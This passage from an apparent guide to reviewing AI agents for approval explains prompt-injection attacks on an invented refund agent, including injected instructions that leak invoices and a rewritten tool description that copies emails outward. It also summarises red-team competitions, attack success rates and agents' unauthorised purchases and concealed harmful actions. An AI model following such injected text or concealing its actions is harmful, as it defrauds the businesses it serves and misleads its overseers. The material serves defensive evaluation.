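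Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, which probably made them less careful than people protecting their own systems. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although paid testers may get bored sooner than employees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

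Better permission prompts seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a report for an auditor. The user has said to send only summary totals, but an injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

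The researchers had 80 volunteers judge similar requests, half of them harmful, with one of four types of prompt. Volunteers who saw a short, conventional description approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. The rate was 43.3% with the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt used the same facts to state the overall consequence, such as that the attachment came from the full invoices.

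Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the difference between the log and the connected statement might be due to chance. With careful prompts, volunteers also rejected somewhat more harmless requests, and their median decision took 33 seconds with the connected statement, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt. Even with the best prompt, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests in the study were harmful, and supervisors who rarely see an attack may well be less alert.

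Another idea is to have users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. In the study, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things.

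The share of unrequested activity blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that approved each action. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still made most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. This suggests that a company should not let an agent's users set its rules. If Agent B never needs to delete a customer, the shop can remove that option instead of relying on someone to refuse it.

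In Yan's study, people who approved each action did about as well as the automated reviewer or better, whereas in Anthropic's experiment they did far worse. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions about familiar things such as purchases and messages, while Anthropic's testers saw a long series of technical commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and contrasts a system that requests five approvals a day with one that requests five hundred. These figures are illustrative, but the comparison is consistent with both results.

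Agent B's conditions are probably manageable by this standard. If customers ask for 60 refunds a day and Agent B issues 20 of them alone, supervisors have to decide on the other 40, which would take about 22 minutes at 33 seconds each. The shop could reduce the clerks' work by having customers confirm a new email address through a link sent to the old one, which would also be safer than relying on a clerk's guess.

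*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, after a supervisor refuses a $140 refund, Agent B might ask for $120, or issue $50 without asking. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a long record of approvals would be a poor reason to stop asking.

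### When people avoid the controls

People who get too many prompts may turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough about what would happen. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people whose agents behaved well had nothing to report.

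Employees may also avoid the review. In a survey for Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of 492 knowledge workers said they had used an AI tool at work without approval. Asked why, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team already used the tool, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. In Merge's *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026), 28% of employees said IT's approval process was so slow that they skipped asking.

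These surveys are limited because both companies sell products for managing AI access, and Okta's question covered chatbots as well as agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents specifically. It says this figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, but they may not know what their colleagues do. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but it seems safe to say that using unsanctioned AI is common and that slow approval is one of several causes.

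Faster approval would therefore help only partly, since convenience and colleagues' habits seem to matter more. Still, an agent that reads only public documents and can't send anything should not wait in the same queue as Agent B. OpenAI recommends telling people which limit blocked their task and what evidence would justify an exception. If Agent B's limits make it nearly useless, the clerks may start pasting tickets into personal chatbot accounts, where none of the shop's limits apply.

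### What reopens an approval

These conditions apply to the agent as it was on the day of the review. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment that could change its impact. The table lists other changes that could make an approval outdated, with examples for the restricted Agent B.

| Change | Why it matters | Example with Agent B |
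|---|---|---|
| New tool, or a new action in an existing one | It adds paths from every untrusted input | Letting Agent B cancel orders adds two paths, from tickets and from attachments |
| More data | A successful attack can disclose more | The customer record now includes a date of birth |
| More autonomy | Fewer actions wait for a person | Raising the approval threshold to $100 doubles the possible daily loss to $2,000 |
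| New execution environment | The old isolation may no longer apply | The vendor moves Agent B to servers with open internet access |
| New model version or harness settings | Earlier test results may no longer hold | The vendor switches to a cheaper model |
| Changed tool description | The model may use the tool differently, or follow text in the description | The email tool's description now says to copy every message to an outside address |
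| Agent feature in an approved product | It may use access that nobody granted to an agent | The shop's accounting software gains an assistant that can pay suppliers |

Reviewers can easily overlook a new model version because the agent's permissions stay the same. Some models in the public competition on prompt injection were much easier to mislead than others, so changing the model could make an agent considerably more vulnerable. Harness settings also affect how often attacks succeed. In the tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when its coding agent had full access, and 5.83% of the time with automated review switched on. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but this comparison is between two settings of the same model.

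Tool descriptions need attention because the model reads them. Yan explains that a running agent using MCP queries a server for its tools and receives their names, descriptions and input formats. No central authority verifies that these descriptions are complete or accurate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents choose tools more often when the descriptions are persuasive. An attacker who controls a server could therefore change an agent's behaviour by editing a tool's description, without changing the agent or its permissions.

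A harness can keep a copy of each approved description and block the tool if the current one differs. OpenAI similarly recommends blocking any newly exposed action until the responsible person has reviewed it. Software can help sort the changes, but it makes mistakes. When Yan had a language model label 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions, it identified the main action correctly for 90% but matched the full set of human labels for only 69%. The tools were deliberately difficult, so it might do better on ordinary ones. Comparing descriptions would not catch a server that changes what a tool does without changing its description, which is another reason to keep limits in the affected system.

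Features added to approved products may be the hardest changes to notice. *Why Your Vendor's Embedded AI Agents Can Reach Your Data*, by CloudEagle.ai, which sells software for finding such features, describes how a vendor can add an agent to a product that already has an access token or a service account. The agent then uses the same access. No new application appears, and the traffic goes to a familiar address, so the usual alerts don't trigger. The agent may then ask a user for more permissions during setup, or connect to other services. It can also keep running after the employee who set it up has left the company.

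CloudEagle.ai has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is plausible and follows from how tokens work. Its recommendation to require a new approval for each release of an embedded agent is sensible, at least when the agent can act on data or reach new systems. GitLab's list of material changes might not cover such an agent if the vendor ran its own model, because no other company would process the data.

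A change can trigger a new review only if the reviewer learns of it. Channel Dive reports that in another Okta survey, only 47% of companies said they knew about all the AI agents on their networks. The shop can use its contracts to require vendors to announce new models, tools and agent features in advance, and to leave new features off until the shop turns them on. It should also set an expiry date for the approval, in case a vendor forgets to announce a change.

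Vendors may release changes every week, and if each one needed a full review, reviewers would soon approve them without much scrutiny. The enforced limits make much of that work unnecessary. If the help-desk vendor changes Agent B's model, the lookup tool will still open only one record and the refund tool will still stop at 20 unapproved refunds, so the shop can repeat a short set of tests and check the quality of the replies. If the vendor adds a tool, the reviewer has to examine the new paths and how they combine with the old ones. Restoring Agent B's access to every customer's record would remove one of the main reasons for approving it, so a request to do that should go through the whole review.

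## What does a red-team report on an agent show?

Until someone attacks Agent B, the shop has only its reviewer's reasoning to suggest that the limits work. A red-team report records what testers achieved when they attacked a system. It resembles the penetration-test report that reviewers already know, but reading it the same way can lead to mistakes.

A penetration-test report mostly lists flaws that anyone can reproduce. If a tester finds that changing a number in a web address reveals another customer's invoice, a developer can follow the same steps and see the same invoice. Once the developer fixes the page, the steps stop working and the team can close the finding.

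An attack on an agent may work once and then fail, even though nothing has changed. After the 2026 competition on prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, including on the models they had originally misled. Many did not work reliably when repeated, although attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time. A single failed attempt is therefore very little evidence that an agent resists an attack, so testers have to repeat their attacks and estimate how often they succeed.

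Some findings about agents are ordinary software flaws. If the lookup tool opens any customer's record when a tester calls it directly, it will do so every time, and a developer can fix it.

### What a usable report contains

The entries in this table come from an invented test of Agent B, with the shop's six limits in place.

| Item | Entry for Agent B | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version the vendor runs, with extended thinking on | Another version or setting may be much easier to mislead |
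| Configuration | The shop's live instructions, copied to a test account | Different instructions can give different results |
| Tools | Lookup, refund and email, with the permissions the shop approved | The tools determine what a successful attack can do |
| Safeguards | One run with the vendor's injection filter on, one with it off | The difference shows how much depends on the filter |
| Attacker's knowledge | Testers knew the tools and limits but had not seen the instructions | Attackers who know more will probably succeed more often |
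| Number of attempts | 300 tickets per goal in each run, using 60 different approaches | Ten attempts and 300 can give the same percentage |
| Definition of success | The refund tool pays up to $50 for an order that arrived intact | A stricter definition gives a lower rate |
| Result | 12 of 300 with the filter on, 31 of 300 with it off | This is the attack success rate, 4% and about 10% |
| Harm reached | $50 per success, at most $1,000 a day | The same rate would be far worse if each success disclosed a customer's record |
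| Fix | The refund tool sends a claim to a clerk unless the courier also reported damage | The reviewer can see whether code or the model enforces it |
| Retest | 3 of 300 with the filter on, half of them new attacks | A fix may block only the wording that the testers first used |

At a success rate of 4%, an attacker would need about 500 tickets to get 20 refunds and reach the daily limit. The limit caps the shop's daily loss, and the success rate roughly indicates how much work an attacker would need to do to reach it.

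Like the threat model, a report should separate what the agent attempted from what it completed. Suppose the testers also tried to get a refund above $50 without approval, and failed in all 300 attempts. In the log, Agent B requested such a refund nine times, and the refund tool held each one for a supervisor. The zero success rate is therefore evidence about the refund tool. The model was still misled in 3% of attempts, which would matter if the shop later raised the limit.

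### What a success rate means

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in one of Anthropic's tests as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem", which seems right for any agent that strangers can contact repeatedly.

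A clean result has a similar limit. If the true attack success rate were 1%, testers would still see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). No successes in 300 attempts therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. For other clean results, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so 30 attempts give a bound of about 10%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

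Small tests also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. A fall from 12 successful attacks in 300 attempts to 3 in 300 is fairly good evidence of an improvement. With only 50 attempts before and after the fix, a fall from two successful attacks to none could easily be luck.

These calculations assume that the attempts represent what attackers would do. Three hundred slight rewordings of one ticket are closer to a single test than to 300. The calculations also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which readers can check against published results. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities, risks and tests, gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has similar figures for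 an older model. The fourth column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the success rate per attempt.

| Test, by model | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Predicted chance of at least one success | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
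| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

The predictions are too high because successes cluster in a few scenarios. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of them well. Based on that average, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 5%, but in the vulnerable scenario it is about 54%.

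A company runs its agent in only a few situations, so it needs to know whether those resemble the scenario where the agent is weak. For Agent B, a report should give separate results for tickets and attachments, and for each goal, as well as any overall average.

Attempts can also fail to be independent because attackers learn. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have discovered an effective method and reused it. A test of 300 attempts may end before attackers find such a method.

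### What two public competitions found

Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming tools and runs public contests, held a competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, a user persuades a medical assistant to open another patient's records, much like the threat to Agent B's customer database. Software judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK institute and its US counterpart.

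More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model for each kind of target behaviour. The published overall success rate of 12.7% is the share of user sessions that succeeded, and one session can contain many attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. Both figures are legitimate, and a vendor could choose whichever suited it, so a reviewer should always ask whether a success rate is measured per session, per attempt or in some other way.

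Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones. Attacks that participants typed into the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those they hid in material such as log entries succeeded in 27.1%. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for its GPT-5.6 models. A tester who only chatted with Agent B and never uploaded a PDF could therefore give the shop a misleadingly good result.

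The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, covered only indirect attacks and added agents that write code or operate a screen. Attacks on agents that called ordinary tools succeeded most often (4.82%), followed by attacks on computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). The large drop from the 27.1% in 2025 doesn't show that agents became safer, because the later rates count attempts instead of sessions, the scenarios were new, and the organisers usually counted an attack only if the agent's final reply concealed it.

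That last requirement lowered the rates a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the conditions in about half of those, which gives the published 8.5%. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Agent B's shop loses $50 on a fraudulent refund whether or not Agent B mentions it, so the shop should count every harmful action.

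The competition was more useful for comparing models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which made it harder to favour or avoid a sponsor's product, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by CAISI, the centre within NIST that evaluates AI systems, concludes that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. More capable models were not consistently more robust, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

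The attackers' skill matters too. On Gray Swan's leaderboard for the 2025 competition, five people tied for first with 924 distinct breaks each, which suggests they were running out of targets. Each won between about $3,700 and $9,300 in total. If a thief could gain much more than that from a company's agent, a few days of testing by two junior consultants provides little reassurance.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

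The cheapest way to test an agent is to run a stored collection of attacks. AgentDojo, from 2024, was an early and influential example for agents that use tools. Researchers could use it to compare models and defences on the same indirect injections, but according to the comparison by Dziemian and colleagues, it did not cover coding or computer use and had no regular updates. It is now mainly of historical interest, and a good score on it in a vendor's report from 2026 would be weak evidence that an agent resists current attacks.

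*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, explains why a fixed collection of attacks can mislead. According to Dziemian and colleagues, it found that attackers who adapted to a defence could easily get past it, even when its reported attack success rate was 0%. A defence can get better at recognising the attacks in a collection without getting much better at resisting new ones. Anthropic also warns in the Opus 5 card that known attacks can give a "false sense of security".

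The result can also depend on which stored attacks are used. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition and tried them on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. A vendor that tested a strong model only with attacks collected from a weak one could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero.

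Even a difficult benchmark soon becomes dated. Zou and colleagues built one from the 2025 competition, and most of the models they tested broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it because recent Claude models had nearly perfect scores. These scores probably reflect real progress, but they may also partly reflect training against similar attacks. The organisers of the later competition share attack data with developers so they can improve their models, which helps security but makes the old attacks less useful as a test.

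Stored attacks are still useful for checking that a known weakness has not returned after an update. CAISI argues that security tests must also keep changing, because real attackers tailor their methods to each target and defence. A test of Agent B should therefore include people or an automated attacker able to work out why an attempt failed and try something else.

### Results with and without safeguards

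Anthropic tested Opus 5 against adaptive attackers. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them. All of these results are from runs with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

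| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% / 2.09% | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.56% / 0.18% |
| Computer use | 7.14% / 5.11% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 0.54% / 0.25% |
| Browser | 31.5% / 0.08% | 29.7% / 0% | 3.70% / 0% |

"Safeguards" means different things in different rows. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The classifier may explain why safeguards seem to work so much better in the browser, but the tests also differed in other ways.

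An existing safeguard may add little protection. In Anthropic's earlier tests of its browser extension, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A vendor could truthfully have said that its product had safeguards whether the success rate was 7.6% or 1.4%.

None of the 1,290 attempts against auto mode succeeded, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.2% per attempt. But attempts in the same environment are not independent, so it is safer to count environments. There were no successes in any of the 129 environments, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar environments that ten such attempts would break.

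Vendors and buyers should not ignore small differences in the table, but they should not read too much into them either. In computer use without extended thinking, Opus 5's rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic turned the probes on. The increase was one additional success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic treats as noise.

The tests could also understate or overstate what a determined attacker could do. In the coding test, Shade had practised on earlier models before it attacked the new ones, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic had also not yet started the public bug bounty in which people attack the model directly. On the other hand, the attackers could practise on the test scenarios, whereas Anthropic notes that repeated attempts on a real system are more likely to be noticed.

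OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both internal and external results. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training as well as in these tests, so outside results are better evidence of how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

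Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5, also within 15 attempts and on a Gray Swan benchmark. The two system cards support comparisons within each card but not a precise ranking across them, so these figures don't establish that Opus 5 is about four times as hard to mislead as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, with 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's larger set also included attacks from April. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models as the public can use them.

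These figures will soon be out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has its own system card. Reviewers should look up the version their vendor runs, which may well be older and cheaper.

### Why a developer's score does not transfer to a customer

Suppose the help-desk vendor tells the shop that Agent B runs on a model with an attack success rate of 0.45%. That is Mythos 5's rate in coding, without safeguards. Its rate in the browser test was 29.7%. Agent B doesn't code or browse the web, so it isn't clear which figure is more relevant, or whether either is.

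The same setting can have opposite effects in different environments. Without safeguards, extended thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A vendor that turned thinking off to save money could therefore make its browser agent safer but its coding agent more vulnerable. VentureBeat reports an even larger contrast between environments for the older Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%.

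Even a figure for the right kind of task would leave out much of Agent B, because the developer did not test the shop's instructions, refund policy or customer records. The tests may also have included safeguards that Agent B lacks. Anthropic's probes and auto mode belong to its own products, and a help-desk vendor that builds its own harness around the model might have no equivalent.

A developer's test can also overstate the risk. It may count an attack as successful when the model outputs a request for a harmful action, even though the shop's refund tool could block that action. Agent B, with its six limits, might therefore be fairly safe on a model with a mediocre score. The developer's score is most useful for choosing between models when everything else about the agent will stay the same.

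In its reply to NIST, Anthropic says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. It adds that companies in regulated sectors can't make informed decisions about accepting risk without standard methods for testing threats like prompt injection against their own uses. This admission carries some weight because a model developer might be expected to argue that its own tests are enough.

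The shop could run its own test on a copy of Agent B with dummy customers, giving testers the list of four paths that still need no approval and a few days for each. The testers could call the tools directly to check whether the limits hold, then send repeated tickets and attachments to estimate roughly how often Agent B can be misled into issuing a refund or sending a harmful email. If one attempt in 50 succeeds on an email path, the shop doesn't need a more precise figure to know that the path needs attention.

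### Who paid, what was in scope and what was published

Vendors commission many of the red-team tests of their own products, sometimes because a customer or a certification scheme requires one. A vendor that pays for a test can choose the tester, the product version and the date, and may be able to keep a bad report private. The results can still be accurate, and outsiders often couldn't run the test without the vendor's help. Reviewers can ask whether the testers controlled their own methods, whether the vendor could edit the report, and whether earlier tests of the same version exist.

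Outside testing is also less independent than the number of published results suggests. Gray Swan ran both competitions, built the Shade tool that Anthropic uses, and supplied benchmarks for the Anthropic and OpenAI system cards. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, on an open model from the company Reflection, lists four Gray Swan tests in its contents. AI developers helped sponsor the competitions, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the second paper. The government institutes' involvement and the anonymous model names are reasons to trust the results, but a blind spot in Gray Swan's methods would probably affect many of these documents at once.

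The scope of a test can hide more problems than a biased tester would. If the testers had no access to Agent B's email tool, they could truthfully report that they found no way to leak data. A reviewer can compare the scope with the agent's paths and mark any path the testers did not try as untested.

Tests limited to prompt injection also miss harm that an agent causes without an attacker. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted results such as unauthorised purchases and disclosed data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases, or 8.0% when it had a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Astra's rates were 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. OpenAI designed these situations to be difficult, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work.

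Developers also differ in how much they publish. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one section, which tested known attacks on connectors and gave a score where higher is better. Anthropic reported attack success rates for several kinds of task, where lower is better, so 98% on OpenAI's scale and 2% on Anthropic's could mean the same performance. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because its recent models nearly always pass it.

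Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and none on the closed models, because a full list would help criminals. They gave the complete data to the British and American institutes. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the published rates, but they can use the testing software, which the researchers also released. It runs simulated scenarios, so the shop's testers would still have to write their own tickets, attachments and false warranty claims for Agent B.

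## What do SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the newer AI certifications establish?

A red-team report covers one version of an agent over a short period. Vendors also send reviewers audit reports and certificates, which cover longer periods and more of the company, but usually much less of what the agent does. The table compares the documents the shop might receive from the help-desk vendor, which runs Agent B's harness and email tool. Two of the issuers are HITRUST, a private company whose certifications are common in American health care, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them.

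| Scheme | Who issues it | What they examine | Period | What the buyer receives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An accounting firm | The design of the vendor's controls | One date | A detailed report, usually in confidence | Whether the controls work in practice |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accounting firm | The design and operation of the controls | Several months, often a year | The same, with each test and its result | How the agent responds to hostile text |
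| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | How the vendor manages information security | Three years, with yearly audits | A certificate and, on request, the list of controls | Test results; how the product behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the vendor manages AI | Normally the same cycle | A certificate with a stated scope | How any particular agent behaves |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor; the Cloud Security Alliance lists it | Nothing beyond the vendor's own answers | When the vendor answers | A public questionnaire, sometimes with a badge | Whether the answers are true |
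| STAR for AI, Level 2 | An outside auditor; the alliance lists it | AI controls, on top of an ISO or SOC 2 audit | That of the underlying audit | A public listing | How the customer has set up the agent |
| HITRUST ai1 and ai2 | HITRUST, after an outside assessor's work | Up to 44 AI security requirements, on top of a general assessment | One year for ai1, two for ai2 | A certification and a report | Privacy, ethics and transparency |
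| AIUC-1 | AIUC, after an outside auditor's work | A named agent's controls, and its response to attacks | One year, with tests every three months | A certificate and, if the vendor shares it, a report | The customer's own tools and settings |

### Does SOC 2 cover agents?

People who promote newer certifications often say that SOC 2 does not cover AI agents. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls but not risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection.

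The criteria that accountants use for SOC 2 describe what controls should achieve, and the vendor chooses the controls. For example, the vendor has to restrict access to its systems, approve and test changes, and watch for signs of an attack. The criteria apply to whatever system the vendor puts in scope, which can include an agent.

Suppose the help-desk vendor requires that an engineer test every change to Agent B's model and a manager approve it. In a Type 2 audit, the accountants would pick some of the year's changes and look for the test record and the approval. They could also check who can use the email tool's credentials, and whether anyone followed up on alerts from the agent's logs. These checks are useful because poor access control contributed to most of the damaging incidents described earlier.

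However, the criteria do not require anyone to attack Agent B with prompt injections. The vendor could make such a test one of its own controls, for instance by promising to run one every month, and the auditor would then check that it did. If the promise didn't limit the share of attacks that could succeed, the vendor could keep the promise even if 30% of them succeeded every month.

### How to read scope, exceptions and subcontractors

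Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance". There is no pass mark, and the accountants instead give an opinion on whether the controls met the criteria. If they qualify that opinion, the controls met the criteria except in some respect that the report describes. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim to be "SOC 2 compliant" without reading the report.

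The vendor's description of its system, near the beginning of the report, sets the scope of the audit. Suppose the report covers the "help-desk platform" for all of 2025, and the vendor launched Agent B in February 2026. The name on the report matches the product the shop is buying, but the auditor never examined the agent. The vendor may offer a "bridge letter", in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since the audit period ended. No auditor has checked that letter, and adding an agent is an important change.

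Even if the description mentions Agent B, a reviewer should check whether it also covers the agent's parts. It might include the harness but omit the email tool, which is the part that could send a customer's record to a stranger.

Exceptions appear next to the tests that revealed them. Suppose the following year's report includes Agent B, and the auditor found that 2 of 25 sampled changes to its model or instructions had no approval. The overall opinion could still be favourable, so a reviewer who read only the first few pages would miss the exception. The shop should ask what the two changes were, because an unapproved correction to a greeting matters much less than an unapproved new tool. It should also ask whether the vendor checked the changes the auditor did not sample.

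A clean audit sample, like a clean red-team test, doesn't rule out failures. If the auditor had found approvals for all 25 randomly chosen changes, up to about 11% of all changes could still have lacked approval, at 95% confidence.

The auditor's method matters as well as the result. Journal of Accountancy warns that in a rushed examination, accountants may rely too much on inquiry, which means taking the vendor's word. A test described as "asked the head of engineering whether managers approve model changes" provides much weaker evidence than one described as "inspected the approvals for 25 changes", although both could appear in the report with no exceptions noted.

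A SOC 2 report may not cover tests of a vendor's subcontractors, which is easy to overlook. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines a subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, the report names the subcontractor and lists the controls the vendor expects it to run, but the auditor does not test them. The help-desk vendor's report might carve out both the company that hosts its servers and the developer that runs Agent B's model. Since the model developer receives the text of every ticket, the shop should ask for that developer's SOC 2 report and check that it covers the service the vendor uses, not just another product such as the developer's chat app.

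The controls that the report leaves to the customer might include restricting the tools connected to the agent. In that case, the vendor's auditor has assumed that the shop limits its lookup tool, so the shop can't use the report as evidence that it has.

### Whether the auditor did the work

All of this assumes that the auditor performed the tests. Journal of Accountancy reports that dozens of companies now sell software that collects evidence for SOC 2, and that some promise a report within weeks or even hours. Most of these companies are not accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports, but some have built networks of mostly small accounting firms that do. One auditor says that any five reports from such a source can be identical except for the client's logo. The people quoted work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, so they have a reason to complain, but their examples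 are specific enough for a buyer to check.

In 2026, more serious allegations appeared about one such software company, Delve. Coalfire's *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* describes an investigation alleging that Delve gave hundreds of startups reports based on templates, with fabricated evidence and conclusions written before clients had described their companies. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve disputed its critics' account, saying that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used. Coalfire, itself an audit firm, calls the case extreme.

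The allegations are unproven, but the precautions they suggest take little effort. IANS advises Delve's customers to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests, and to compare the report's conclusions with how security works at the company. A buyer can check any vendor's report in a similar way. If the help-desk vendor has 15 employees and its report describes quarterly meetings of an eight-person audit committee, the reviewer should ask who attends those meetings.

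Other accountants also review the work of firms that issue SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance on the risks of issuing these reports in high volumes. A buyer can ask for a firm's latest peer review result.

### What an ISO certificate adds

ISO writes standards, and separate certification bodies audit companies against them. For ISO/IEC 27001, the auditor examines a company's management system, meaning how the company identifies its risks, assigns people to deal with them, checks the results and corrects mistakes. According to Copla's *CSA STAR*, a Cloud Security Alliance certificate based on this standard lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

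An auditor might find an entry for prompt injection in the help-desk vendor's list of risks, with an owner and a plan. The shop would not learn this from the certificate, which is normally a page or two long and contains no test results. It could ask the vendor for that entry, which would be hard to produce if the vendor had never considered prompt injection a risk.

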